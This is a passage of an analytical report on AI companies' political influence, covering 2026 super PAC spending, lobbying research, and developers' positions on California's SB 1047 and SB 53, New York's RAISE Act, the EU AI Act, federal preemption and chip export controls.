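AI developers and their investors spent far more on the 2026 elections than on lobbying. Most of the election money went through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a national AI law that overrides state ones. It has separate committees for backing Republicans and Democrats. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, gave the network $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million.

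The Leading the Future network may have exaggerated its fundraising. It claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports. The network has a reason to announce a large figure, since it hopes to scare legislators away from regulation. Some of its donors are also hard to identify. It routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

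Public First is the main network supporting stricter AI rules. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, lead it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that the money not go toward elections. The nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell how much of the network's money comes from people with a financial interest in AI. A smaller super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, started in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future.

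Meta set up its own committees for state elections. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million through them, starting with races in Texas and Illinois. Totals for congressional races leave this money out, even though states have passed most of the American safety laws that bind developers.

Public First, which supports AI regulation, reported spending more than $63 million on the midterms, while its opponent Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. These figures contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety nonprofit and told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. In Becker's model, the two networks are competing pressure groups, and much of their spending may cancel out. But both depend heavily on money from the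 AI industry, so Public First's spending is weak evidence that the public has organized.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a safe congressional seat in Manhattan. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers to report safety incidents and publish their safeguards. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

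Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but its money may not have caused it. Bores had nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him, and the advertisements against him also made him better known. He told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." To estimate the campaign's effect, a researcher would need to know how Bores would have done if neither network had spent anything.

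Even if the money defeated Bores, it may not have changed how the district's representative will vote, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. Its effect on other legislators would have mattered more. Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that punishes candidates who oppose the industry. A legislator in another state who saw $8 million spent attacking Bores might decide not to introduce a safety bill, and spending records would not show that decision.

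Leading the Future also lost support from two donors over the campaign. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, an investor and the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

### Why the November results say little

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 had won their seats when NDTV Profit counted, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. On these numbers alone, Leading the Future looks much more effective.

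But Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. A committee that supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance should expect about 41 wins (38 from the first group and three from the second), even if its money has no effect. This is Dahl's chameleon problem again. Public First's lower success rate might only mean that it chose harder races.

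The timing of the spending suggests that neither network tried hard to decide who controlled Congress. Sledge used federal records and independent race ratings to find that, by late October, the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Spending on primaries in safe seats makes sense for a group that wants allies in office, because the winner will almost certainly enter Congress. Money spent on a general election that is already decided is more likely to buy goodwill.

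*Election results*, Molly White's election tracker, combines the primary spending of AI and cryptocurrency super PACs in 88 seats. The committees got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91%. But only 72% of the money was on the winning side, because the committees spent more per seat, on average, in the contests they lost.

In close races, the national swing toward Democrats probably mattered more than AI money. Leading the Future's Republican committee and an allied one spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham for a South Carolina Senate seat. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Republicans whom Public First supported also lost. Public First's co-founder called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but neither Graham's defeat nor a victory in a safe seat shows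 what voters thought of a candidate's backers.

Economists have run into this problem in other elections. Candidates who look likely to do well attract more money, which makes money look more effective than it is. In a 1994 article, Steven Levitt compared House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, which kept each candidate's lasting appeal and the character of the district roughly constant. He estimated the effect of challengers' spending at about a tenth of what earlier studies had found.

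### Why companies spend so little

AI companies' political spending is small compared with what they have at stake. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), or about 2 cents for every $100 of its revenue. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) puts AI super PACs' spending on congressional races at $79 million and cryptocurrency committees' spending at $170.5 million, although crypto is a much smaller industry.

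Americans spent about $3 billion on the national elections of 2000, while the federal government was spending nearly $2 trillion a year. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, argues that companies should have been giving far more if contributions could buy policy cheaply. The paper reviews dozens of studies of whether contributions changed legislators' votes. In about three-quarters of the tests, money had no statistically significant effect or appeared to move votes against the donors' wishes. The paper's own analysis pointed to legislators' parties, beliefs and voters as the main influences.

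They concluded that most contributions are a form of consumption. People give to a campaign because they care about politics and enjoy taking part, much as they might give to a charity. That could describe some of the AI donors, who hold strong views about the technology. But the article predates super PACs, which followed court rulings in 2010. The donors it studied faced legal limits on gifts to a candidate's campaign, and nobody could then put $25 million into a committee like Leading the Future.

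Companies can also have a lot of influence while spending little. In the worked example, the industries paid only half of what they saved. A company might not have to pay anything if officials fear it will invest elsewhere.

#### A profitable bet with a small effect

Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) helps explain how lobbying can be worthwhile even if it rarely changes a law. She collected the federal energy legislation of 2007 and 2008 and the energy industry's lobbying on it, then estimated a model in which companies on both sides of a policy decide how much to spend to change its chance of becoming law.

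Kang found that lobbying had a statistically significant but very small effect on a policy's chance of passing. The average return on lobbying spending was still more than 130%, because the policies were worth so much to the companies. For example, suppose a company spends $1 million to support a law worth $1 billion to it. If the lobbying raises the law's chance of passing by 0.23 percentage points, the expected gain is $2.3 million, a return of 130%.

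An AI developer could similarly profit from lobbying against a safety bill even if the lobbying barely changed the bill's chances. Its spending would show that the bill was important to it, but not that it had much influence over the result. Kang's numbers depend on her model of how companies decide what to spend. Energy companies in 2007 also had long experience of lobbying, and a new industry with fewer established opponents might have a larger effect.

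### When money fails to predict the winner

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and three colleagues, is the broadest test of how resources affect lobbying outcomes in the United States. To avoid choosing only well-known disputes, they drew lobbyists at random from federal disclosure reports and asked each about a recent issue. They followed the resulting 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, using public records and more than 300 interviews. They identified the groups on each side, measured their resources and recorded who got what they wanted.

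The side with more money won only about half the time. Having senior government officials as allies was a much better predictor of winning. On about 60% of the issues, policy hadn't changed after four years, so the groups defending the existing policy usually won.

Part of the reason is that the sides were often mixed. A rich company might work with a small charity against another rich company. AI lobbying is also divided, since Anthropic and OpenAI have supported opposing sides in elections. The researchers also warned that existing policy reflects earlier contests. If wealthy groups won those, they now only have to defend the result, and comparing current budgets with current policy changes would miss their advantage.

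Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress by October 2026, according to POGO. Most bills fail whether or not anyone lobbies against them, so a developer that opposed one of these bills should get less credit for its failure than it might claim. The difficulty of passing bills also hurts Leading the Future, which needs Congress to pass a law overriding state rules. Its spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

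The study can't rule out agenda control, because it started from issues that lobbyists were already working on. It also averaged over many issues, and money may matter more on an obscure technical amendment than on a bill that voters are watching.

### What lobbyists sell

If spending money doesn't reliably get companies the rules they want, they must be paying lobbyists for something else, or at least something less certain. It could be knowledge of an issue or access to the people who decide it.

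*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, tested the value of access by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. The lobbyists' revenue fell by about 24% when that senator left office. The departure didn't change what they knew about policy, so the drop must largely reflect the lost connection.

Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi found evidence in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014) that both connections and expertise matter in lobbying. When a legislator moved to a committee that dealt with different issues, lobbyists connected to that legislator tended to start lobbying on those issues. Someone who sold only expertise in health policy would have no reason to switch to defense. But some specialists had contacts in both parties, which suggests that politicians valued their knowledge.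 Connections raised lobbyists' pay more consistently than expertise did.

Campaign money can help a person get a meeting. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, published in 2016, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local people who had donated to campaigns. The group told about a third of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to be available when they knew the visitors were donors. Because the offices were assigned at random, the difference can't be explained by officials agreeing more with donors. The experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed any votes.

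Six technology companies employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to an Issue One analysis reported by Fortune (2026). Lobbyists' expertise may be more valuable in AI than in most fields, because few legislators can judge a safety test without help. Spending totals don't show how much goes to lobbyists who provide this expertise and how much goes to those with personal connections, such as having worked for a committee's chair.

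### Which side a dollar is on

Lobbying filings are a fairly good guide to a company's priorities. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) lists what the three companies lobbied on in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's topics included chip exports and a bill on who pays for data centres' electricity. OpenAI's included safety oversight and protection from antitrust law when companies share information. Nvidia lobbied on chip exports, quantum computing and 6G networks.

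The filings list topics but don't show whether a company supported or opposed each part of a bill (Exame, 2026). Anthropic gains from limits on chip sales to China and Nvidia loses from them, so adding together their spending on the issue may combine money spent for and against the limits.

Election spending shows which candidate a group wants to win, but that candidate may not share the group's views. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. Donalds then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

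## The record of AI developers on safety laws

Unlike lobbying filings, letters to legislators often show what a company wanted changed in a bill. The best-documented case is California, where developers wrote detailed letters about two safety bills by state senator Scott Wiener. Comparing a developer's requests with each draft shows fairly well how far they were met, though the governor, other companies or the state budget may have caused the same changes.

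### California's SB 1047

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047 of 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write a plan for preventing catastrophes, such as mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Early drafts would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance on these plans, and let the state sue a developer whose plan fell short, even if no one had been harmed.

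In a letter dated 23 July, Anthropic (2024) asked for more than a dozen changes and promised its support only if the legislature made all of them. It argued that AI safety was too new for a state to know which precautions work. Its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic wanted companies to write their own plans and the state to punish them only for failing to follow the plans, lying about them or creating an imminent danger. It said the core of its proposal was that a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if a poor plan had contributed to it.

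About three weeks later, the Assembly's Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and a perjury penalty, and changed the legal standard for developers. Wiener said they took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version. The company thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but wasn't certain.

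This is unusually good evidence of influence, because Anthropic's requests came first, many of the changes matched them, and the bill's author connected the two. But Anthropic may not have been the only cause. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that Wiener also said he had addressed the concerns of other industry leaders and of people who share their models openly. Pluribus News noted that dropping the new agency would probably make the bill cheaper, and controlling costs is the Appropriations Committee's job.

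Some critics opposed the agency for reasons unrelated to developers' costs. Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* argued that a regulator with few real catastrophes to prevent would look for other work. Teachers' unions, for example, might push it to investigate AI tutors that threatened their members' jobs. A legislator convinced by this argument could have wanted to abolish the agency without hearing from Anthropic.

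Other developers still opposed the amended bill. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day as Anthropic's second letter, arguing that the federal government has the expertise to manage risks such as biological weapons. It also warned that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta had sent Wiener their own objections, ThePrint reported, and Meta said the bill would make the state unfavorable to AI development. Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, supported the bill. Developers therefore had no common position for the state to adopt or reject.

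#### The veto

The legislature passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. OpenAI had wanted this outcome, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked for a veto in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that California might well have to act alone if Congress didn't act.

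Newsom objected that the vetoed bill covered only the largest models, but exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which has the same limit. This casts some doubt on his objection. He may have been willing to accept this flaw in a lighter law, or other considerations may have decided the veto.

One possibility is pressure from his own party. Eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives urged him to veto the bill. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the August amendments but said substantial problems remained. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "ill-informed", according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. These politicians may have been responding to developers, protecting jobs in their districts or relying on their own judgment.

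Newsom may also have feared losing the industry. He noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In its letter, OpenAI quoted a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state. If that risk changed Newsom's mind, developers influenced the veto through the kind of business power Lindblom described, whether or not their letters had any effect. The public record doesn't show what he would have done without that risk.

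### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to recommend a new approach. Wiener used their report to write SB 53, which was much less strict than the vetoed bill. It required large developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, but it did not make them liable for harm. Wiener advertised this by ending a social media message with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

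The table compares six of Anthropic's 2024 requests with the two bills.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as passed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but another agency got some of its powers | No such agency |
| Fewer state lawsuits before any harm | Narrowed | Fines for breaking disclosure and reporting duties or the developer's own plan |
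| No identity checks on cloud customers | Checks kept | No checks |
| 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Short deadline kept | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| No whistleblower protection for contractors | Protection kept | Contractors left out |
| Liability that depends on the quality of the safety plan | Adopted | Left out |

By 2025, California had met all three requests in the table that it had refused in 2024. Anthropic may have had a delayed influence, but the state also dropped the liability rule that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal (last row), which left the final law weaker than Anthropic had asked for. Someone else must have wanted a weaker law, and their influence could also explain the other changes. The obvious candidates are Newsom and the companies that had opposed SB 1047.

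#### The last three weeks

SB 53 was at its strongest in July 2025. A California State Assembly analysis from that month describes amendments that added third-party assessments, as the working group had recommended, and a revenue threshold of $100 million. A later analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists 13 further amendments made by 5 September, including ones that removed independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. Developers no longer had to report most types of security breach unless someone was hurt. Cities and counties also lost the power to regulate frontier models themselves, which is a small form of preemption.

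At least one change made the bill stricter. An earlier version defined a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths. At a hearing, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Wiener where that number had come from. The September version lowered the threshold to 50, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

Wiener's office told the newspaper that the changes came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener met with TechNet, a trade group. But his staff would not say who had asked for particular edits, so there is too little evidence to trace the amendments to one company.

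The working group's recommendations can't explain why the legislature dropped audits or raised the revenue threshold. Senator Scott Wiener's office described the bill as enacting those recommendations, but the group had recommended third-party auditing and warned against thresholds based on a company's size. Saving public money is also an unlikely reason to drop the audits if developers were going to pay for them. Industry pressure is a more plausible cause. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill*, citing Politico, reports that the technology industry was partly responsible for a change that reduced the detail companies had to disclose. It is also possible that Newsom wanted a lighter bill and Wiener was trying to avoid another veto.

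The industry got only some of what it asked for. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the CCIA still opposed the bill after the September amendments. The legislature refused their requests to give companies at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a fine, allow more flexibility on incident reports and drop the special whistleblower rules for AI.

These groups also objected that the bill exempted small developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful model. The San Francisco Public Press counted only five Bay Area companies that the law would cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Such narrow coverage is hard to reconcile with the R Street Institute's theory that established developers use safety laws to burden smaller rivals, since raising the revenue threshold protected those rivals.

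#### Why developers took different sides

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly after the September amendments. It said the bill would turn practices that it and several competitors already followed into legal duties. The law therefore probably placed little extra burden on Anthropic. Without a law, developers might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. Rosenbacke and colleagues give this as the reason a cautious developer would want rules that bind everyone.

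OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. The final law partly did this by letting the state's emergency office accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that OpenAI's complaints about stifling innovation had become weaker because the bill no longer required audits and applied only to the largest companies. Google took no public position.

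Developers may have had their largest effect before SB 1047 or SB 53 existed. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their own policies for testing dangerous capabilities when Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. His office described the bill as writing companies' voluntary commitments into law, and SB 53 uses the same approach. If no developer had published such a policy, legislators might have chosen something stricter, such as licensing. They might also have done nothing, because they would have had no working example showing that a safety plan was practical. The policies probably influenced the law's form, but we can't tell whether they made it weaker or stronger.

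### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The New York bill was stricter in several ways. It allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenses, let officials read most of the passages that a company had redacted from its published safety plan, and required developers to report the theft of a model even if the theft had not yet hurt anyone. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark criticized the bill as too broad and said it might harm smaller companies. Its sponsors replied that it applied only to large ones.

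Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The amendments reduced the maximum fine to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result but repeated that they would prefer a federal law.

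The lower fines benefited developers, and industry groups had lobbied Hochul hard. She also had her own reason to follow California, since coordination could help state laws survive challenges based on federal preemption, as MultiState (2025) suggests. President Trump had signed his order against state AI laws about a week before she acted. Some legislators may simply have thought that companies should have similar duties in both states.

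The reporting deadline for developers was 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, although the same companies lobbied both states in the same year. Their stakes and resources can't explain the difference, so it must have come from differences between the two governments or the people negotiating with them.

### The European Union's rules

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate duties for general-purpose models. In 2022, OpenAI told EU officials that such models were not inherently high-risk and should not automatically face the law's strictest requirements. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament pressed for rules on the models themselves. France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023 and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Mistral, a French developer, had lobbied against binding rules.

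The final law imposed binding rules instead of self-regulation. All developers of general-purpose models have to document them and adopt a copyright policy, and developers of the most capable models also have to assess and reduce serious risks. The three governments' position shows that a developer that is neither American nor especially large can still find powerful allies. But France had its own reasons to protect a national AI company, so Mistral's lobbying may not have changed the French position much.

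The EU's AI Act left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply with the law. Developers had their own workshops with the drafters, which gave them a better chance than most campaigners to argue over details. Even so, the code asks developers of the most capable models to use independent outside evaluators in many cases. Two months later, California dropped its audit requirement. Developers had at least as much interest in avoiding outside scrutiny in Europe as in California, so their interests alone can't explain why only California gave way.

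OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the law. Meta must still meet its duties under the law, but it doesn't have to use the code's specific methods.

### Federal preemption

Preemption is a better test of what developers can achieve, because many of them wanted it and the result is easy to observe. OpenAI argued against a "patchwork of state laws" in its 2024 letter on SB 1047, and in March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state rules. Trade groups representing Google, Meta and Amazon also wanted a single national standard.

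In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the provision. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Still, wealthy companies with a sympathetic president failed to get a law they wanted, even though his party controlled Congress.

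Developers were divided over the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it as too blunt, because it would have blocked state laws without putting a national one in their place. But his opposition probably mattered less than that of Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties, who wanted to keep their states' powers. Some senators also worried about losing state laws that protected children and musicians.

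In December 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14365 gave the industry part of what it wanted, a way to pressure states. New York still adopted the RAISE Act days later. A year later, Congress had not passed a preemption law, and the FRONTIER Act would need 60 votes in the Senate.

Developers weakened SB 53 but failed to get federal preemption, which fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that the side defending existing policy usually wins. A group that wants to stop a state bill can succeed in a committee, a full chamber or the governor's office. To get preemption, the same group has to win in both chambers of Congress and persuade the President. The results could therefore be very different even if officials gave developers the same weight in both cases.

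### Government action against developers

In June 2026, the US government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to a Financial Times report summarized by PYMNTS. The case shows that the government was willing to seriously set back a leading developer. It is weaker evidence about developers as a group, because a delay to Fable may have helped Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic released a later version, Claude Fable 5.1, in September.

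The rules for releasing new models then became one of the main subjects of AI lobbying. This makes it harder to compare spending with results, because a company may lobby more after the government acts against it. A researcher who ignored the order of events could find that companies that spent more were treated more strictly and wrongly conclude that lobbying had backfired.

The Federal Trade Commission has also acted against the industry's wishes. An official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, though the investigation may not lead to a penalty. Two months earlier, the FTC had proposed its policy statement on overriding state AI laws. Developers could welcome that proposal and dislike the investigation, so neither decision alone shows whether the agency is independent or captured by the industry.

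AI developers' record on outside audits is also mixed. SB 1047 would have required them, and SB 53 lost its audit requirement before it passed. Among other California bills, AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 proposed private bodies that would certify models. Anthropic's August 2024 letter had already named a system of private regulators, similar to SB 813's, as one possible way to make companies' safety plans effective.

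### The White House accord

Under the White House accord, each of the six signatories is supposed to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, then an outside auditor and an independent board committee review the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that the accord has no penalties, does not require companies to publish the audits and does not limit how fast they develop new models. Without published results, outsiders will have trouble telling whether a company has kept its promise. The accord does acknowledge that turning the commitments into law may make sense later.

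Gan, an economist, models three competing developers to study why the lack of a limit on the pace of AI development might matter. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI models more capable. Moving faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but the other developers share the risk of a catastrophe. In the main scenario, the three developers go through a critical period of AI development in 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. A rule holding all three to a slower pace would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 6%.

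Voluntary restraint reduces the risk much less in the model. If one developer slows down to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 57%. If every developer raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would still be about 54%, because they would keep racing.

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose other values so that the model would produce the assumed racing speed. These percentages are therefore not forecasts. Starting from a 25% risk gives a much smaller difference between racing and a common rule. The numbers matter less to the general point that an agreement doesn't remove the reward for getting ahead if it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

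#### Who wanted the omissions?

Some of the signatories had publicly asked for more than they signed, so the omissions were not clearly a victory for developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published 17 days before the signing, Amodei called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress. ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. Trump opposed restrictions more strongly than any of them. Axios reported that he had said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

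The President's views could therefore explain the missing speed limit even if the companies didn't ask for this. Antitrust law could also explain it, because competitors that agree to delay their products risk being accused of illegal collusion. Even the accord's meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. Public statements are also imperfect evidence of what companies wanted, because a developer that expects the government to refuse a slowdown gains some goodwill and loses nothing by saying it would slow down if everyone else did.

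There is less evidence about why the accord lacks penalties and has private audits. Companies had an obvious interest in both, but the president could not create binding duties without Congress and may have settled for promises. Drafts of the accord or notes from the negotiations would help establish who asked for what.

### Expertise and the Senate hearings

Developers can influence officials by explaining the technology to them, as well as by asking for changes to a bill. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for this kind of influence in six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped short passages from the transcripts by theme to see which ideas about AI both industry witnesses and senators expressed.

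Three ideas stood out in what witnesses and senators said: AI would bring enormous benefits, nobody could stop its development, and American companies had to stay ahead of foreign ones, especially Chinese ones. Senators sometimes repeated the witnesses' claims without their caveats. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer but could not do so yet. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal also said he didn't expect a pause in AI development, although some experts had called for one.

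The study shows that senators and companies talked about AI in similar ways, but not that the senators learned this from the companies. Under Dahl's conditions, an attempt to influence someone has to come before the response, and in some of the study's examples the senator spoke first. Leach notes that Senator Cory Booker and an Nvidia executive both said the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Booker said it at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Senator Chris Coons also warned about Chinese values in AI four hearings before a startup executive gave the similar warning that Leach quotes. The senators may have heard these ideas from companies in private, or both may have taken them from years of public debate about technology.

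The study has other limits. Leach worked alone, so no second coder checked the themes, and the paper quotes representative examples without counting how often each idea appeared. It describes ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives but lists 21 witnesses. The list labels Yoshua Bengio as both an academic and a member of the industry, although he had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

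The shared ideas did not lead senators to reject regulation either. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license developers of advanced AI, but Congress did not adopt the plan. To establish that industry framing affected this outcome, a researcher would need to show that it changed the views of the legislators who refused to support licensing, most of whom were not on the subcommittee.

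### Requests and outcomes

The table rates how well the evidence supports the claim that developers changed each outcome. A low rating means their influence is uncertain, not that it was small.

| Decision | What developers wanted | Outcome | Other possible causes | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 amendments, 2024 | Anthropic wanted narrower enforcement and no new agency | Many requests met | Cost; other companies; supporters of open models | Strong |
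| SB 1047 veto, 2024 | OpenAI opposed the bill; Anthropic leaned toward it | Vetoed | Newsom's own objections; members of Congress | Moderate |
| SB 53 amendments, 2025 | Trade groups wanted lighter duties and penalties | Audits dropped and fines cut, but several requests refused | Newsom's preferences; others in the talks | Moderate for the industry, weak for any one company |
| RAISE Act amendments, 2025 | Industry groups wanted a lighter law | Fines cut, but the 72-hour deadline kept | Wish to match California; threat of preemption | Moderate |
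| EU duties for general-purpose models | Mistral opposed binding rules | Binding duties adopted, with a voluntary code | National industrial policy; pressure from Parliament | Weak |
| Federal preemption law | Many wanted one; Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium | None by December 2026 | Governors; attorneys general; Senate rules | Strong evidence of limited influence |
| Launch of Fable, June 2026 | Anthropic wanted to release it | Halted | Cybersecurity concerns | Evidence of limited influence in one case |
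| White House accord, 2026 | Companies disagreed about a slower pace | No speed limit or penalties | Trump's views; antitrust law; no act of Congress | Weak |

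## The record of compute providers on chip exports and data centres

Few safety laws apply to compute providers, but the US government has restricted their sales to China since 2022. Chip exports are the clearest case in which a compute provider and an AI developer wanted opposite rules. Nvidia wants to sell its chips in China, and Anthropic wants the government to block those sales, even though Nvidia now owns shares in Anthropic. The cloud companies have sided with Nvidia on some rules and against it on others.

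### From the first controls to the worldwide rule

In October 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for selling the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia then designed versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. A year later, the department dropped the data-exchange test and limited how much computing power a chip could have for its size. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that this limit would stop buyers from getting around the rule by combining many small chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip that stayed within the new limits.

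Nvidia kept selling to China this way and so reduced the effect of the export rules without persuading anyone to change them.

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export licensing to most of the world and capped the number of advanced chips that many countries could buy. Nvidia and Oracle opposed it. Microsoft asked for looser limits on friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland. Anthropic asked the new administration to keep the rule and to lower the number of chips that buyers in those countries could get without a license.

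The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia and the cloud companies got what they wanted, but Trump had his own reasons to drop the rule. He was negotiating large chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and his predecessor had introduced the rule. The companies' influence on this decision is therefore plausible but hard to establish.

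The government then took 18 months to issue a replacement. Meanwhile, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but appeared free to rent them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Commerce Department drafted a new worldwide rule that would have required the largest foreign buyers to invest in American data centres, but withdrew it in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* suggests that officials disagreed about how to balance security against spreading American technology. The delay helped Nvidia, but disagreement within the administration could have caused it without any lobbying.

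### Permission to sell the H20 and H200

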